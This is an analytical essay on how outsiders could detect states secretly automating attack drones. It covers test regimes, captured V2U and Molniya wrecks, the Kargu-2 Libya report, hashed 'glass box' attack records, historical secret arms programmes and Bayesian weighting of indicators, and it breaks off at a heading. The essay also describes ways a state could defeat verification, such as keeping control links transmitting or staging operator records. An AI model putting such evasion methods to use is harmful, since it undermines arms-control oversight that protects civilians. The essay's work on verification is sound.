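Testing would plausibly give a secret programme away, as Gubrud and Altmann expect. An autonomous weapon has to cope with an enemy who hides, moves and jams its signals, and engineers can only find out how it fails by letting it choose targets for itself, perhaps with a person ready to stop it.

Their confidence depended partly on their proposed treaty, which would have banned testing as well as use and made soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations. They wrote that concealment would be difficult "especially" if the tests clearly violated accepted norms and a binding treaty. Without such a treaty, an engineer who takes part in an autonomous test has no treaty violation to report.

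The amount of testing also depends on what the state wants to know. A statistical rule of thumb is that if a system makes no mistakes in n independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 3/n. Engineers therefore need about 300 trials without a mistake to show that a drone picks the wrong target less than 1% of the time. Ten reusable drones without warheads, each flying ten times a day, could complete these trials in three days, and few satellites would detect ten drones over a training area.

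But testers learn little from 300 flights over a sunny range about how drones handle smoke, snow or decoys, and they can't learn from ten drones what happens when 1,000 search the same valley. The drones might all attack one tank or block each other's way, as the robots in the OFFSET exercises sometimes did with far fewer vehicles. The testing argument is therefore much stronger for a large swarm that has to coordinate than for a drone that hunts for targets alone.

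Simulation can replace some of the large trials. A state can run a million simulated attacks in a building that looks like any other data centre. One of the PLA requests that Probasco and colleagues read was for a system to coordinate autonomous vehicles. The system was to work with simulation models and support reinforcement learning, a method by which software improves through trial and error. But a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought of. If they misjudge how an enemy will disguise its tanks, the software will learn to find the wrong thing, and only real trials will reveal the mistake.

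A state can hold many of those real trials openly. The Diplomat published an article, cited in CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways*, on PLA-linked research into lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, so evidence of such research does not by itself expose a secret. Civilian programmes also provide cover. CSIS describes Russian plans to expand test ranges for civilian drones by 2030 and expects the military to benefit.

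Semi-autonomous weapons probably provide the best cover for testing full autonomy. During an ordinary exercise, the software can record which target it would have attacked and when, while the operator makes the actual decision and outside observers see only people approving strikes. Engineers then compare the software's choices with the operator's. After a few thousand engagements, they know a good deal about how the weapon would perform alone, although it has never attacked anything without permission.

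A state at war can also test weapons in combat. CSIS judges that Russia has probably used the V2U as a fully autonomous weapon and keeps modifying it, although the V2U has killed or injured civilians. A state at peace that is planning a surprise attack cannot do this, but it can test abroad. The leaked Alabuga documents describe drone tests in Kazakhstan and Türkiye, according to UNITED24 Media. Analysts who watch only domestic ranges may miss such tests, but testing abroad also adds foreign witnesses.

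The strongest test evidence would be drones repeatedly finding and hitting moving targets with no radio or cable link from launch to impact. Because the targets move, the drones could not be relying on preprogrammed coordinates, and without a link no pilot could be choosing targets during the flight. To recognise such a test, an intelligence service would need images of the range and recordings of its radio traffic from the same time. A state that expected to be monitored could hide the automation by keeping the control link transmitting throughout, with nobody giving orders.

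## Captured weapons, behaviour in combat and attack records

Some drones crash, run out of power or fail to explode, so an army that attacks with thousands of them leaves many for the enemy to examine. Examiners can check whether a drone was able to receive orders, and can sometimes read its program. Kallenborn argues that arms control should focus on this kind of evidence instead of production and purchases.

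But the evidence comes late. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the HUR, first noticed the V2U, a small Russian attack drone, at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). People who saw the drone there could not tell how it would choose its targets. The first known attack with one followed in February 2025, and the HUR published its analysis of the parts in June. If a state saved its autonomous mode for the opening of a war, investigators would have no useful wreck to examine until the war had begun.

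### What examiners can learn from a wreck

A recovered drone may hold flight logs, altitude data, pictures and video. Examiners can also trace its parts and work out what its software does. Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomous operation if a drone seems unable to receive remote commands. A state that wants people to order each attack must give the drone some way to receive the order. Before concluding that a drone had no such link, examiners must rule out a fibre-optic cable and a modem that the explosion destroyed. Even then, a missing receiver only shows that nobody controlled the drone in flight. A one-way drone sent to fixed coordinates doesn't need a receiver either, so examiners also have to find a sensor and software that could search for a target. Finding a receiver doesn't show that a person was in control, because the software may attack without waiting for orders.

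An AI processor is much weaker evidence. Examiners keep finding the Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the US company Nvidia, in Russian drones. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone*, Nvidia says it sells these modules to students, developers and start-ups. The computer may only steer the last stretch of a flight, and such basic automation is now common. CSIS reports that this automation is standard in every mass-produced version of the Molniya, a Russian drone made of foam and plywood that originally cost about $300.

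A drone can have some autonomous capability without a specialised AI chip, so Kallenborn goes too far in treating the chip's absence as strong evidence that the drone has none. He writes in the same essay that a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

How much computing a weapon needs depends on what it has to recognise. Telling a tank from a tractor in blurred video takes a neural network and a fairly fast processor, but steering towards whatever moves takes much less. CSIS says the Molniya's basic homing system follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying the object. The pilot has to pick the object first, but a programmer could make the drone attack the first moving thing it found on a road. That weapon would be crude and very dangerous to civilians, but still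 fully autonomous. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at radars that are transmitting, so it doesn't need pictures.

Examiners can also overlook the processor that runs a drone's AI. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* reports that Ukrainians recovered a Molniya with no antenna, whose AI ran on the flight computer. If that is right, someone who looked only for a separate AI module would have wrongly concluded that the drone wasn't autonomous. A missing AI chip is therefore good evidence that a drone can't tell tanks from tractors, but much weaker evidence that it can't attack without an operator. A better test would be whether any processor on board can handle the data from the drone's sensors.

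Military drones are also harder to examine than commercial ones, whose parts and software are often already known. Kallenborn notes that a military drone may destroy itself or encrypt its data.

### The V2U with and without a modem

The V2U drones that the HUR described in June 2025 each had a good camera, a laser sensor pointing at the ground, one satellite-navigation module, a storage drive and a Jetson Orin. A Russian pilot could also fly the drone manually through its modem, which had a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator.

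According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, the HUR inferred from the single navigation module that Russia had "likely" given up on satellite navigation because of jamming. It said the drone "presumably" navigated by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. The agency was less cautious about targeting. Hubina (2025), in *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, quotes it as saying that the drone's key feature was its ability to search for and select targets autonomously. The published parts support only the weaker claim that the drone could run such software. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that it was unclear what the drones had been trained to attack.

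Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who examines captured drones, reported that in May 2025 seven V2Us formed a circle over the village of Velykyi Burluk, then dived at vehicles near a parcel depot and at people in a market. CSIS concludes that the drones chose these targets themselves. But CSIS also reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July still had modems, so in May operators could have seen the market on video and ordered the attack. If software did choose the targets, Long War Journal suggests that either it could not reliably tell civilian targets from military ones, or someone had programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides drive them.

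Better evidence came in the autumn. By then Beskrestnov had seen at least three V2Us without a modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, and he concluded that the drone now navigated and attacked entirely by itself. Three is a small sample, but if half of all V2Us still had modems, the chance that three random captures would all lack one is only one in eight (½ × ½ × ½). Some doubt remains because Russia also builds a reconnaissance version that lands by parachute. Some of the captured drones may have been this version, which doesn't attack and can do without a modem because it brings its pictures back.

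Later reports are less consistent. In February 2026 Beskrestnov photographed a V2U with a modem again, this time one that relays signals from drone to drone, according to Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), based on an interview with him, dates the start of AI control in V2Us to 2026, which is hard to reconcile with what he concluded in 2025. The article may have summarised him imprecisely. But different batches of the same drone evidently had different equipment, so a wreck from November is weak evidence about the drones Russia launched in February.

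### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a gas station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian investigators told The New York Times about this drone and others used against the city. The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas. One computer was not encrypted, so experts could examine its stored terrain images and code, which they said revealed the kinds of target it had learned to recognise and attack.

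Code is better evidence than any list of parts, because finding an autonomous option in a captured drone's software proves that the option exists. Inspectors who read a weapon's software in peacetime can hardly prove that it has no such option.

It is still unclear whether software chose the target in Zaporizhzhia. The investigators believe that a person programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, where software would pick the exact point to hit, such as a propane tank. If the gas station was the target, a person selected it, but if the tank was the target, software did. The US directive on autonomy does not settle the question because it does not specify what selecting a target involves. It is also uncertain whether the software's choice killed anyone. Andrew Kramer, who reported the story for The New York Times, wrote that the drone hit a wall while navigating towards the gas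 station, so the deaths may have resulted from a steering error.

Officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. Everyone known to have read the code works for a country at war with Russia. Ukraine is also testing weapons in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov.

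### Reactions too fast and groups too numerous

Outsiders with no wreck to examine have to judge a weapon by its behaviour. Altmann named two warning signs, very fast reactions and swarms in too many groups, but both can have innocent explanations.

People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and much longer to decide whether a shape is a tank. The radio link adds more delay. If a truck comes out of a tunnel and a drone turns towards it within a tenth of a second, nobody ordered the attack after seeing the truck emerge. But someone may have ordered it earlier, for example by marking the truck before it drove into the tunnel. The drone may also have been reacting to something other than a target. Beskrestnov reported that Russia was training V2Us to dodge Ukrainian interceptors, which would automate their flight but not their attacks.

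Anyone timing the reaction must also know when the target came into the drone's view, which may not be when the observer first saw it. A state could defeat the test by programming a two-second delay before each attack. This would sacrifice some of the speed that made autonomy attractive, though that might matter little against slow targets.

Video of an attack can sometimes show whether a person or a program was steering. CSIS asked Ukrainian specialists about footage of a Lancet, a Russian attack drone, hitting a Ukrainian sea drone, and they thought the flight path looked more like a human pilot's than a program's. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Lancet that locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris, a mistake few pilots would make. In both cases, the footage is evidence only about who steered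 during the last seconds, and a person may have chosen the target before that.

Kallenborn suggests watching whether drones adapt to events when hundreds of them attack, to rule out preprogrammed routes. For example, such routes can't explain 300 drones splitting into 60 groups, with each group attacking a convoy that set off after the launch. If all 60 attacks come within one minute and a person needs a minute to approve each, about 60 people must have been on duty. Observers should therefore count separate decisions instead of drones, and compare that count with the number of operators the state had available.

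The Russian cases are too small for this test, because the seven V2Us over a village and the group of about six Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia could have had one pilot per drone. Larger attacks may now be possible. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), a weapons expert at the defence information company Janes said Ukraine could launch hundreds of its Hornet drones towards a general area over 100 miles away and let AI direct them to military targets.

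For small groups of drones, radio silence is more informative than their number. A drone can receive orders without transmitting, but nobody can see through its camera unless it sends back pictures. According to Meduza, none of the drones in the Zaporizhzhia group was transmitting. If Ukraine's monitoring was good enough to establish that, and the drones had no cable to carry video, then no pilot was picking targets from their video.

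### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known accusation that an autonomous weapon attacked people rests on a short passage in a March 2021 report by a UN panel of experts. The panel was describing fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, when forces of Libya's Turkish-backed government drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. In the passage, reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the panel wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone made by the Turkish company STM. In the next sentence, quoted in Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), the panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator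 and weapon.

The word "or" leaves open which kind of weapon attacked any particular convoy. The second sentence describes the weapons' programming, which is not quite the same as reporting that one of them found and attacked a target alone. Operators can fly the Kargu-2 by hand, and the panel did not explicitly say that an autonomous weapon had killed anyone (KPBS, 2021). Ismail Demir, the head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that the Kargu-2 had operated in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish weapons could have the technology.

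Remnants of a Kargu-2 turned up in Libya, according to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. Such remnants can show that the drone was there, but not whether it was in autonomous or operator-controlled mode, because both modes use the same parts. Investigators would have needed a log from the drone or a recording from the operator's screen to determine that. Three years later, Altmann still wrote only that early autonomous weapons "may have been used" in Libya.

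### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to preserve such recordings for every attack. Their scheme assumes a treaty that requires a person to order each attack by an uncrewed weapon, and an organisation that checks compliance. In outline, it works like this:

1. The control station records what the operator sees, her hands on the controls, the commands she gives, and codes that identify her and her commander. The state keeps this record.
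2. A device at the station computes a hash of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and stores it with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a glass box because, unlike a black box, it has a publicly known design.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. This box also notes when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
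4. Inspectors regularly copy the hashes and check that the boxes work.
5. Months later, when the information no longer matters for the fighting, the inspectors select some attacks and ask the state for the original records. They compute the hashes again and compare them with the stored ones.

Nobody can reconstruct the video from its hash, so the state can hand over hashes during a war without giving away secrets. Changing a single bit of the video afterwards would produce a different hash, so if the hashes match, the record is the one that the state sealed at the time. The two clocks show whether the order came before the shot, and the station's code in the weapon's box proves that the station and the weapon were in contact.

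Random checks can cover a large war with little work. Suppose a state files 10,000 records and has altered 1% of them after sealing. If inspectors check 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one altered record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. But checking records cannot reveal an attack that has no record. To find such attacks, inspectors need an independent list of attacks, and Altmann suggests collecting information from witnesses and the internet. An attack on that list with no matching hash would be the clearest sign of a violation, provided inspectors can tell whose drone it was.

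The scheme can't guarantee that the record is genuine. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command. A hash protects a recording against later changes, but it can't show whether the recording was staged. Software could issue the order while someone at the console pretends to give it. A genuine record, however, would show whether the operator studied the target for a minute or approved it in one second, which inspectors couldn't learn from counting operators.

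One-way drones weaken the scheme because the attack destroys the weapon's box. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before impact and that the station compute both hashes. All the evidence would then come from equipment held by the state. Jamming could also cut the link near the end of the flight, so even an honest state would have many incomplete records. A dishonest state could therefore blame jamming for gaps in its own.

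The equipment would not cost much, since armies already record their remote attacks and the hashing software exists. But Altmann wrote in 2024 that the concept still needed development and testing, and that nobody had yet studied systematically how states might cheat.

Even a scheme that nobody could cheat would not detect an autonomous mode that the state had never used, because the records begin with an attack and the inspectors check the glass boxes, not the program that controls the weapon. A state could fight a small war for years with an operator ordering every strike, submit flawless records, and keep the autonomous program ready for a larger war. The first missing records would then date from the opening attack of the larger war, and the inspectors might not ask for them until months later.

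## Past attempts to detect secret arms programmes

No army is known to have prepared an autonomous mode in peacetime and kept it secret until a war, so nobody can check whether outsiders would have noticed. Other secret or suspected arms programmes are the closest comparison. Foreign officers saw much of Germany's rearmament in the 1920s as it happened. In the 1950s American analysts predicted hundreds of Soviet bombers that were never built. Western governments suspected a Soviet biological weapons programme for years without realising how large it was. In 2002 the CIA mistook rocket tubes for uranium centrifuge parts.

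### Germany's army of 100,000

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and denied it tanks, military aircraft and a general staff. The army's commander, Hans von Seeckt, prepared it to grow. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US arms control agency, describe it as a cadre force, a trained core that a state can later build into a much bigger army. Soldiers learned the jobs of the ranks above their own, so that a corporal could later lead a platoon of recruits.

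The clearest sign of this was the number of non-commissioned officers. Some writers claim that there were 40,000 in the army of 100,000, or 40%, compared with about 120,000 in an army of two million in 1914, or 6%. A share that high probably means an army expects to add more privates. Burns and Urquidi do not vouch for the 40% figure, but in 1926 the Allies ruled that non-commissioned officers must not exceed a quarter of the enlisted men.

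The army also discharged soldiers early. The treaty required them to serve for twelve years, which kept the number of trained civilians small. After a general inspection in 1924 and 1925, Allied inspectors reported that early discharges had reached 25% of the army's strength, and concluded that the army was trying to pass as many men as possible through its ranks.

The pilots were harder to count because many of them trained abroad. Johnson (2021) describes a network of secret bases and factories in Soviet Russia, where the German military developed weapons and trained officers between 1922 and 1933. About 120 fighter pilots had trained at the Lipetsk airfield by 1933. Gordon (2018), in *Long-Term Deception*, an article in the CIA's professional journal, explains how the army hid this training. It "discharged" officers for the length of their course, disguised aircraft bound for Lipetsk as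 mail planes, and paid for the school by inflating other items in the defence budget. The navy used a private flying company, which trained only a dozen young officers a year, according to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, so they were easy to miss among civilian flying students.

According to HistoryNet, more than 1,000 Allied officers and officials set up headquarters in Berlin in 1919 to inspect German disarmament. But they had no access to Russia, and Germany's military cooperation with Russia became public only in 1926. Inside Germany, a liaison office in the defence ministry obstructed them. Gordon writes that they often visited sites that had been warned, and followed up rumours of baby carriages that could be reassembled into machine guns. The Allies withdrew the inspectors in January 1927, although the inspectors' final report stated that Germany had never intended to disarm.

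Foreign governments continued to find evidence that Germany was breaking the restrictions on its army. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, reported that the German defence ministry's telephone directory listed a forbidden general staff ("Generalstab") that the official army list omitted. His attaché in Berlin estimated that about 7,000 men had received training beyond the legal limit in 1929. Milne thought that the German army was not yet a danger but was laying the foundations for a large expansion.

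He was right on both counts. German documents that the Allies captured in the Second World War show that from 1925 the army planned to mobilise 21 divisions, or about 300,000 men, but lacked the weapons for them. The expansion still took more than 18 months after Hitler ordered it in 1933.

The Allies did not detect everything important about Germany's military pilots. Burns and Urquidi conclude that no significant evasion went undetected and that the Allies failed at enforcement, not verification, but their own account lists Germany's cooperation with Russia among the things inspectors did not uncover in the early 1920s. Gordon adds that the inspectors missed the defence ministry's disguised aviation staff, and that Germany later built airfields almost unknown to the Allies. Outsiders understood that Germany meant to expand its forces, but they did not know how many pilots it had.

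Past estimates of trained personnel could be badly wrong. In October 1933 the French general staff put the German army at about 140,000 men, within the range of 110,000 to 160,000 that historians later gave. Four months later Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 trained men. French assessments at that time often included members of Nazi organisations, most of whom trained only at weekends. Anyone who took Russia's target of 1.5 million drone operators at face value could overcount in the same way.

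Good evidence was also hard to use. In August 1933 France sent Britain a dossier on German violations, and the British War Office agreed with 90% of it. The foreign secretary, John Simon, still refused to support a formal complaint. He wanted to save a disarmament conference, but he also argued that Britain's information came from secret sources and could not serve as public proof. Similarly, a government that learned of covert automation from an informant might be sure of the facts but unable to show them to anyone without exposing the informant.

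### The bomber gap

After Hitler announced his air force in 1935, Germany began to exaggerate its strength. Gordon describes mass displays in which transport aircraft repainted as new bombers flew with fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. Within months, British officials were accepting inflated estimates, after years of accepting low ones.

American analysts had similar trouble with Soviet bombers twenty years later. At an air display near Moscow in July 1955, Western observers saw more of the new Bison jet bombers than they had expected. According to a popular account, the same few aircraft circled out of sight and flew past again. Analysts knew roughly how large the bomber factories were, and assumed that output would rise as it would at an American manufacturer with a big order. By 1956 they officially forecast that the Soviet Union might have around 800 heavy bombers by 1960.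 The US Air Force favoured the higher estimates and stood to receive new bombers in response. Congress added roughly $900 million to the Air Force's budget that year.

The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers in 1960. Its factories could have built more, but the Bison bomber did not have the range to reach most American targets and return, and Soviet leaders were putting their money into missiles.

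The estimates were corrected mainly by photographs from the U-2, a high-flying American spy plane that first photographed Soviet territory in July 1956. They showed far fewer Bison bombers at Soviet bases than the estimates implied. The forecasts still took a few years to come down, because each flight covered only a strip of the country and bombers missing from one airfield might have been parked at another.

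In 1933, Georges Mandel, a French member of parliament, claimed that 18 German aircraft factories were working at full speed. French intelligence agreed that the factories were working, but not that they were at full speed. Burns and Urquidi cite figures that put German output that year at about 30 aircraft a month, or fewer than two per factory. In the Second World War, serial numbers gave better estimates of German tank production because they came from tanks that Germany had built.

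The forecast of 800 bombers was more than four times too high. A similar overcount of drones would make it look as if a country had too few operators for them when it did not. Photographs would be less useful for correcting the error than they were in 1956, because a Bison bomber had a wingspan of about 50 metres and needed a long runway, while small drones fit in crates.

### Biological weapons in civilian institutes

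The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded the work that the treaty banned. Much of this work took place under Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially developed medicines and vaccines. Its institutes and factories, together with the military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people on the programme.

Foreign governments had some signs of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Satellites could photograph the buildings, but a plant that grows bacteria for weapons looks much like one that grows them for vaccines. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. The US government suspected a leak. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to go and check. *Governing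 dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) links the treaty's failure to detect the programme to this lack of verification and to its reliance on states' own reports.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described much more. American and British experts already had Pasechnik's account when they visited several of the sites in January 1991, but their hosts still denied that the work was for weapons. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Researchers who mapped the victims of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk later found that most had lived or worked in a narrow band downwind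 of the military laboratory.

Pasechnik's defection shows that an insider can expose a secret arms programme, but he left about fifteen years after the Soviet programme Biopreparat began. If 1,000 people knew enough to reveal the programme, which is a guess, they kept the secret for 15,000 person-years before one of them defected and revealed it. Thirty programmers keeping covert automation secret for five years would add up to only 150 person-years, so at the Soviet rate the chance that one of them would defect is about 1%.

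That figure is probably too low for most countries. Soviet scientists could rarely travel and faced severe punishment for talking, whereas programmers can change employers, and a single defection is a very weak basis for estimating a rate anyway. But the calculation does show why a small group is so much safer for a state than a large one. Secrecy is also easier to keep if the state has no organised opponents with inside sources. An opposition group made Iran's secret nuclear work public in 2002, as Wasil and colleagues note.

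### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Before the 1991 war, Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons in secret facilities that international inspectors had missed. A decade later, American analysts had good reason not to underestimate Iraq again.

In 2001 the United States learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of high-strength aluminium alloy. A gas centrifuge separates uranium isotopes in a tube that spins extremely fast, and some early centrifuges used aluminium. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, and in October 2002 a joint assessment by the US intelligence agencies cited the tubes as major evidence that Iraq was restarting its nuclear weapons programme. But the State Department's intelligence bureau and centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets.

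The tubes were 81 millimetres across, the same width as a rocket that Iraq already made from the same alloy. They were too narrow for a centrifuge, and their walls were about three times too thick. Supporters of the centrifuge theory replied, reasonably, that Iraq had asked for more precise dimensions than a simple rocket needed, but Iraqi engineers had apparently tightened the specifications because their rockets were inaccurate. International inspectors who returned to Iraq before the 2003 invasion judged that the tubes were for rockets. American investigators agreed after the invasion, and found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its centrifuge programme.

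The analysts were right that the tubes could have been reworked for nuclear use, but they gave too little weight to how well the tubes suited their ordinary use. A drone computer much more powerful than its declared use requires would be a reason for suspicion. But as with the tubes, the better specification may have a mundane explanation, such as a bulk discount or an engineer who wanted room for later improvements.

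### What carries over to covert automation

The German case supports the idea that training can reveal a state's intentions, but the sign there was a surplus of trained people. Seeckt's army had more leaders than 100,000 men needed, which is hard to explain innocently, whereas a shortage of drone operators has many innocent explanations. The nearest equivalent in a drone force would be officers who practise directing 10,000 vehicles when their operators could control only 1,000. Germany also had to start early because a good sergeant takes years to train. A state can train drone operators in weeks or months, so it can leave less evidence of this kind.

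Civilian cover worked in both the German and the Soviet programmes. Gordon describes the Heinkel 111, which entered service as an airliner with a smoking lounge in the space intended for the bomb bay. Airliners of the time had lounges, so a foreign passenger could sit in it without discovering its military purpose. The cameras and computers in drones can be explained in a similar way, as equipment for automated navigation.

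The comparison is weaker for the conversion itself. Versailles forbade Germany to have anti-tank guns, so its soldiers drilled with dummies. Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British military attaché in Berlin, examined one in 1931. The barrel was wooden, but the carriage, shield and sights were real steel. He reckoned that the army could arm every unit in a few hours if it had secretly made barrels and stored them with the regiments.

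This closely resembles last-minute conversion, except that the missing part was a gun barrel. Someone had to forge thousands of barrels and the regiments had to store them, so an informant or a surprise inspection could have found them. Germany's pilots also needed airfields, and Biopreparat needed fermenters, but a software change leaves no parts in storage to find.

Earlier stages, such as purchases and large trials, would leave some physical evidence, and there would also be people managing the secret. Gordon advises analysts to look for the office that coordinates a long deception, like the bureau Germany set up in 1934 to manage its rearmament. A much smaller office could manage covert automation, but someone would still have to keep two versions of the software apart and prevent units from accidentally loading the secret one during an exercise. Gordon admits that information about such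 offices is among the hardest to collect.

### The record of nuclear inspections

Nuclear arms control has a much longer record of deliberate attempts at detection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of agreement: those that stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, those that limited American and Russian missiles, and those that ban nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure. But these systems have faced few known attempts at serious cheating, so the lack of known failures is weaker evidence of their effectiveness than it seems.

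The weaker inspection systems failed to detect some secret programmes. Under the standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state declares its nuclear sites, and inspectors check that no material goes missing from them. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a site under these safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities elsewhere, and the inspectors did not notice them. The negotiators had not designed the system to find undeclared sites, partly because they expected national intelligence agencies to do so.

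Operator counts could fail in a similar way. A state could invite foreigners to count the people at its drone schools and confirm the declared number, while putting its effort into something the count does not cover.

Iraq's near success led governments to negotiate a stronger agreement, which gives IAEA inspectors access to many more places. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. Inspectors took samples at three suspected Iranian sites and found uranium particles from human activity at all of them. They had learned of at least some of the sites through tips from other governments, and Baker thinks the IAEA cannot replace such tips with its own work. The IAEA can also take a long time to clear an honest state. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states under the stronger agreement.

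The other successes also depended on signs that instruments could detect. A worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. The United States accused Russia of secretly flight-testing a banned missile, a violation that radar can help to reveal. Earlier, inspectors at North Korea's declared sites had discovered that the country had separated more plutonium than it reported. Baker is fairly hopeful about verifying future AI treaties, but he is writing about the training of large models on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count.

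Another weakness of the record, which Baker acknowledges, is that it would not include any secret a state kept well enough. He doubts there are many, because states usually want nuclear weapons for deterrence or prestige and so have a reason to reveal them. Of the ten states that acquired them, only Israel and South Africa were slow to say so. This argument is much weaker for covert automation. A state that wants its drones for a surprise attack gains nothing by announcing what they can do, and if it never fights the war, the secret may never come out.

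For the same reason, we cannot calculate a detection rate from the four historical cases. Only the German and Soviet biological programmes were real secret efforts that outsiders could have found, and calculating a rate would require counting all such programmes, including those that nobody has discovered. A false-alarm rate would require the number of innocent states that analysts examined and correctly cleared, and historians seldom write about those. Cases picked for their different outcomes will also include both successes and failures, whatever the true rates are.

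## How reliable the indicators are together

The historical cases give no detection rate for covert automation, so an analyst has to supply her own estimates. She can still calculate what those estimates imply when she combines several indicators, and how much the result changes if one estimate is wrong.

### What one indicator is worth

An indicator's likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the indicator is to appear if a force is secretly automated than if it is not. Each time an analyst sees an indicator, she multiplies her odds that the force is secretly automated by that indicator's ratio. The percentages in the following examples are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

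Suppose that 5% of states with armed drones are automating them covertly. Suppose also that outsiders would see an operator shortfall in 60% of the covert cases and in 20% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. The odds were 1 to 19 before the analyst saw the shortfall and are 3 to 19 afterwards:

probability = 3 ÷ (3 + 19) ≈ 14%

If 5% of Altmann's roughly 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft were automating covertly, that would be two countries. About one of those two would show a shortfall, and so would about eight of the 38 honest countries. An analyst who accused all nine would be wrong about eight of them.

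The same shortfall raises the probability to only 3% if the base rate is 1%, but to 43% if the base rate is 20%.

If the analyst finds no shortfall, she learns even less. Under the same assumptions, 40% of covert cases and 80% of honest ones would show no shortfall, so the ratio is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5, and the probability of covert automation falls from 5% to about 2.6%. A fully staffed drone force is weak evidence of honesty because a state that automates covertly may have trained enough operators anyway.

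*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a general form of this problem. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but needs a lot of varied evidence to show that it lacks one. Inspectors can sometimes avoid this difficulty by tracking an ingredient that exists in a known, limited quantity. The more of it they can account for in permitted uses, the less remains for secret ones. This might work for the specialised chips in AI data centres, which only a few factories make. It works badly for drones, whose small computers are sold to students and hobbyists, and not at all for operators, since covert automation doesn't use them up.

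### Indicators with a shared cause

If the analyst finds a second indicator with a ratio of 3 that is independent of the operator shortfall, the odds rise to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. Independence here means that an honest state with a shortfall is no more likely to show the second indicator than an honest state without one, and that the same is true of covert states.

Few pairs of indicators meet this condition. A state with few operators also needs few flight simulators, whatever it intends to do with its drones. Among states already short of operators, perhaps 90% of the covert ones and 75% of the honest ones would have few simulators. A lack of simulators therefore has a likelihood ratio of only 90 ÷ 75 = 1.2, and raises the probability of a covert force from 14% to about 16%. An analyst who wrongly treated the two indicators as independent would report 32%.

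To avoid this mistake, she can ask whether the second indicator would still surprise her if the first turned out to have an innocent cause. A force that mostly sends its drones to fixed coordinates, for example, will have few operators, flying school places, simulators and control stations. She should count these as one indicator, however many reports describe them.

An error in the estimated number of drones can also produce several false indicators at once. If an analyst overestimates a state's production by a factor of five, the state will appear to have a large stockpile, a high ratio of drones to operators and a shortage of operators. Orders for cameras and orders for processors also share a cause, because a programme to automate the last stretch of a flight needs both. Even indicators with separate causes can be wrong together if their data come from one source, as most figures for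 Russia's drone forces do.

Occasionally, two indicators together are stronger evidence than their separate strengths would suggest. For example, a shortage of radio receivers rules out a common innocent explanation for an operator shortfall, which is that each operator supervises many vehicles. An analyst who finds a shortfall should therefore look for evidence that would be unlikely if the best innocent explanation were true.

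### Ranking the five families

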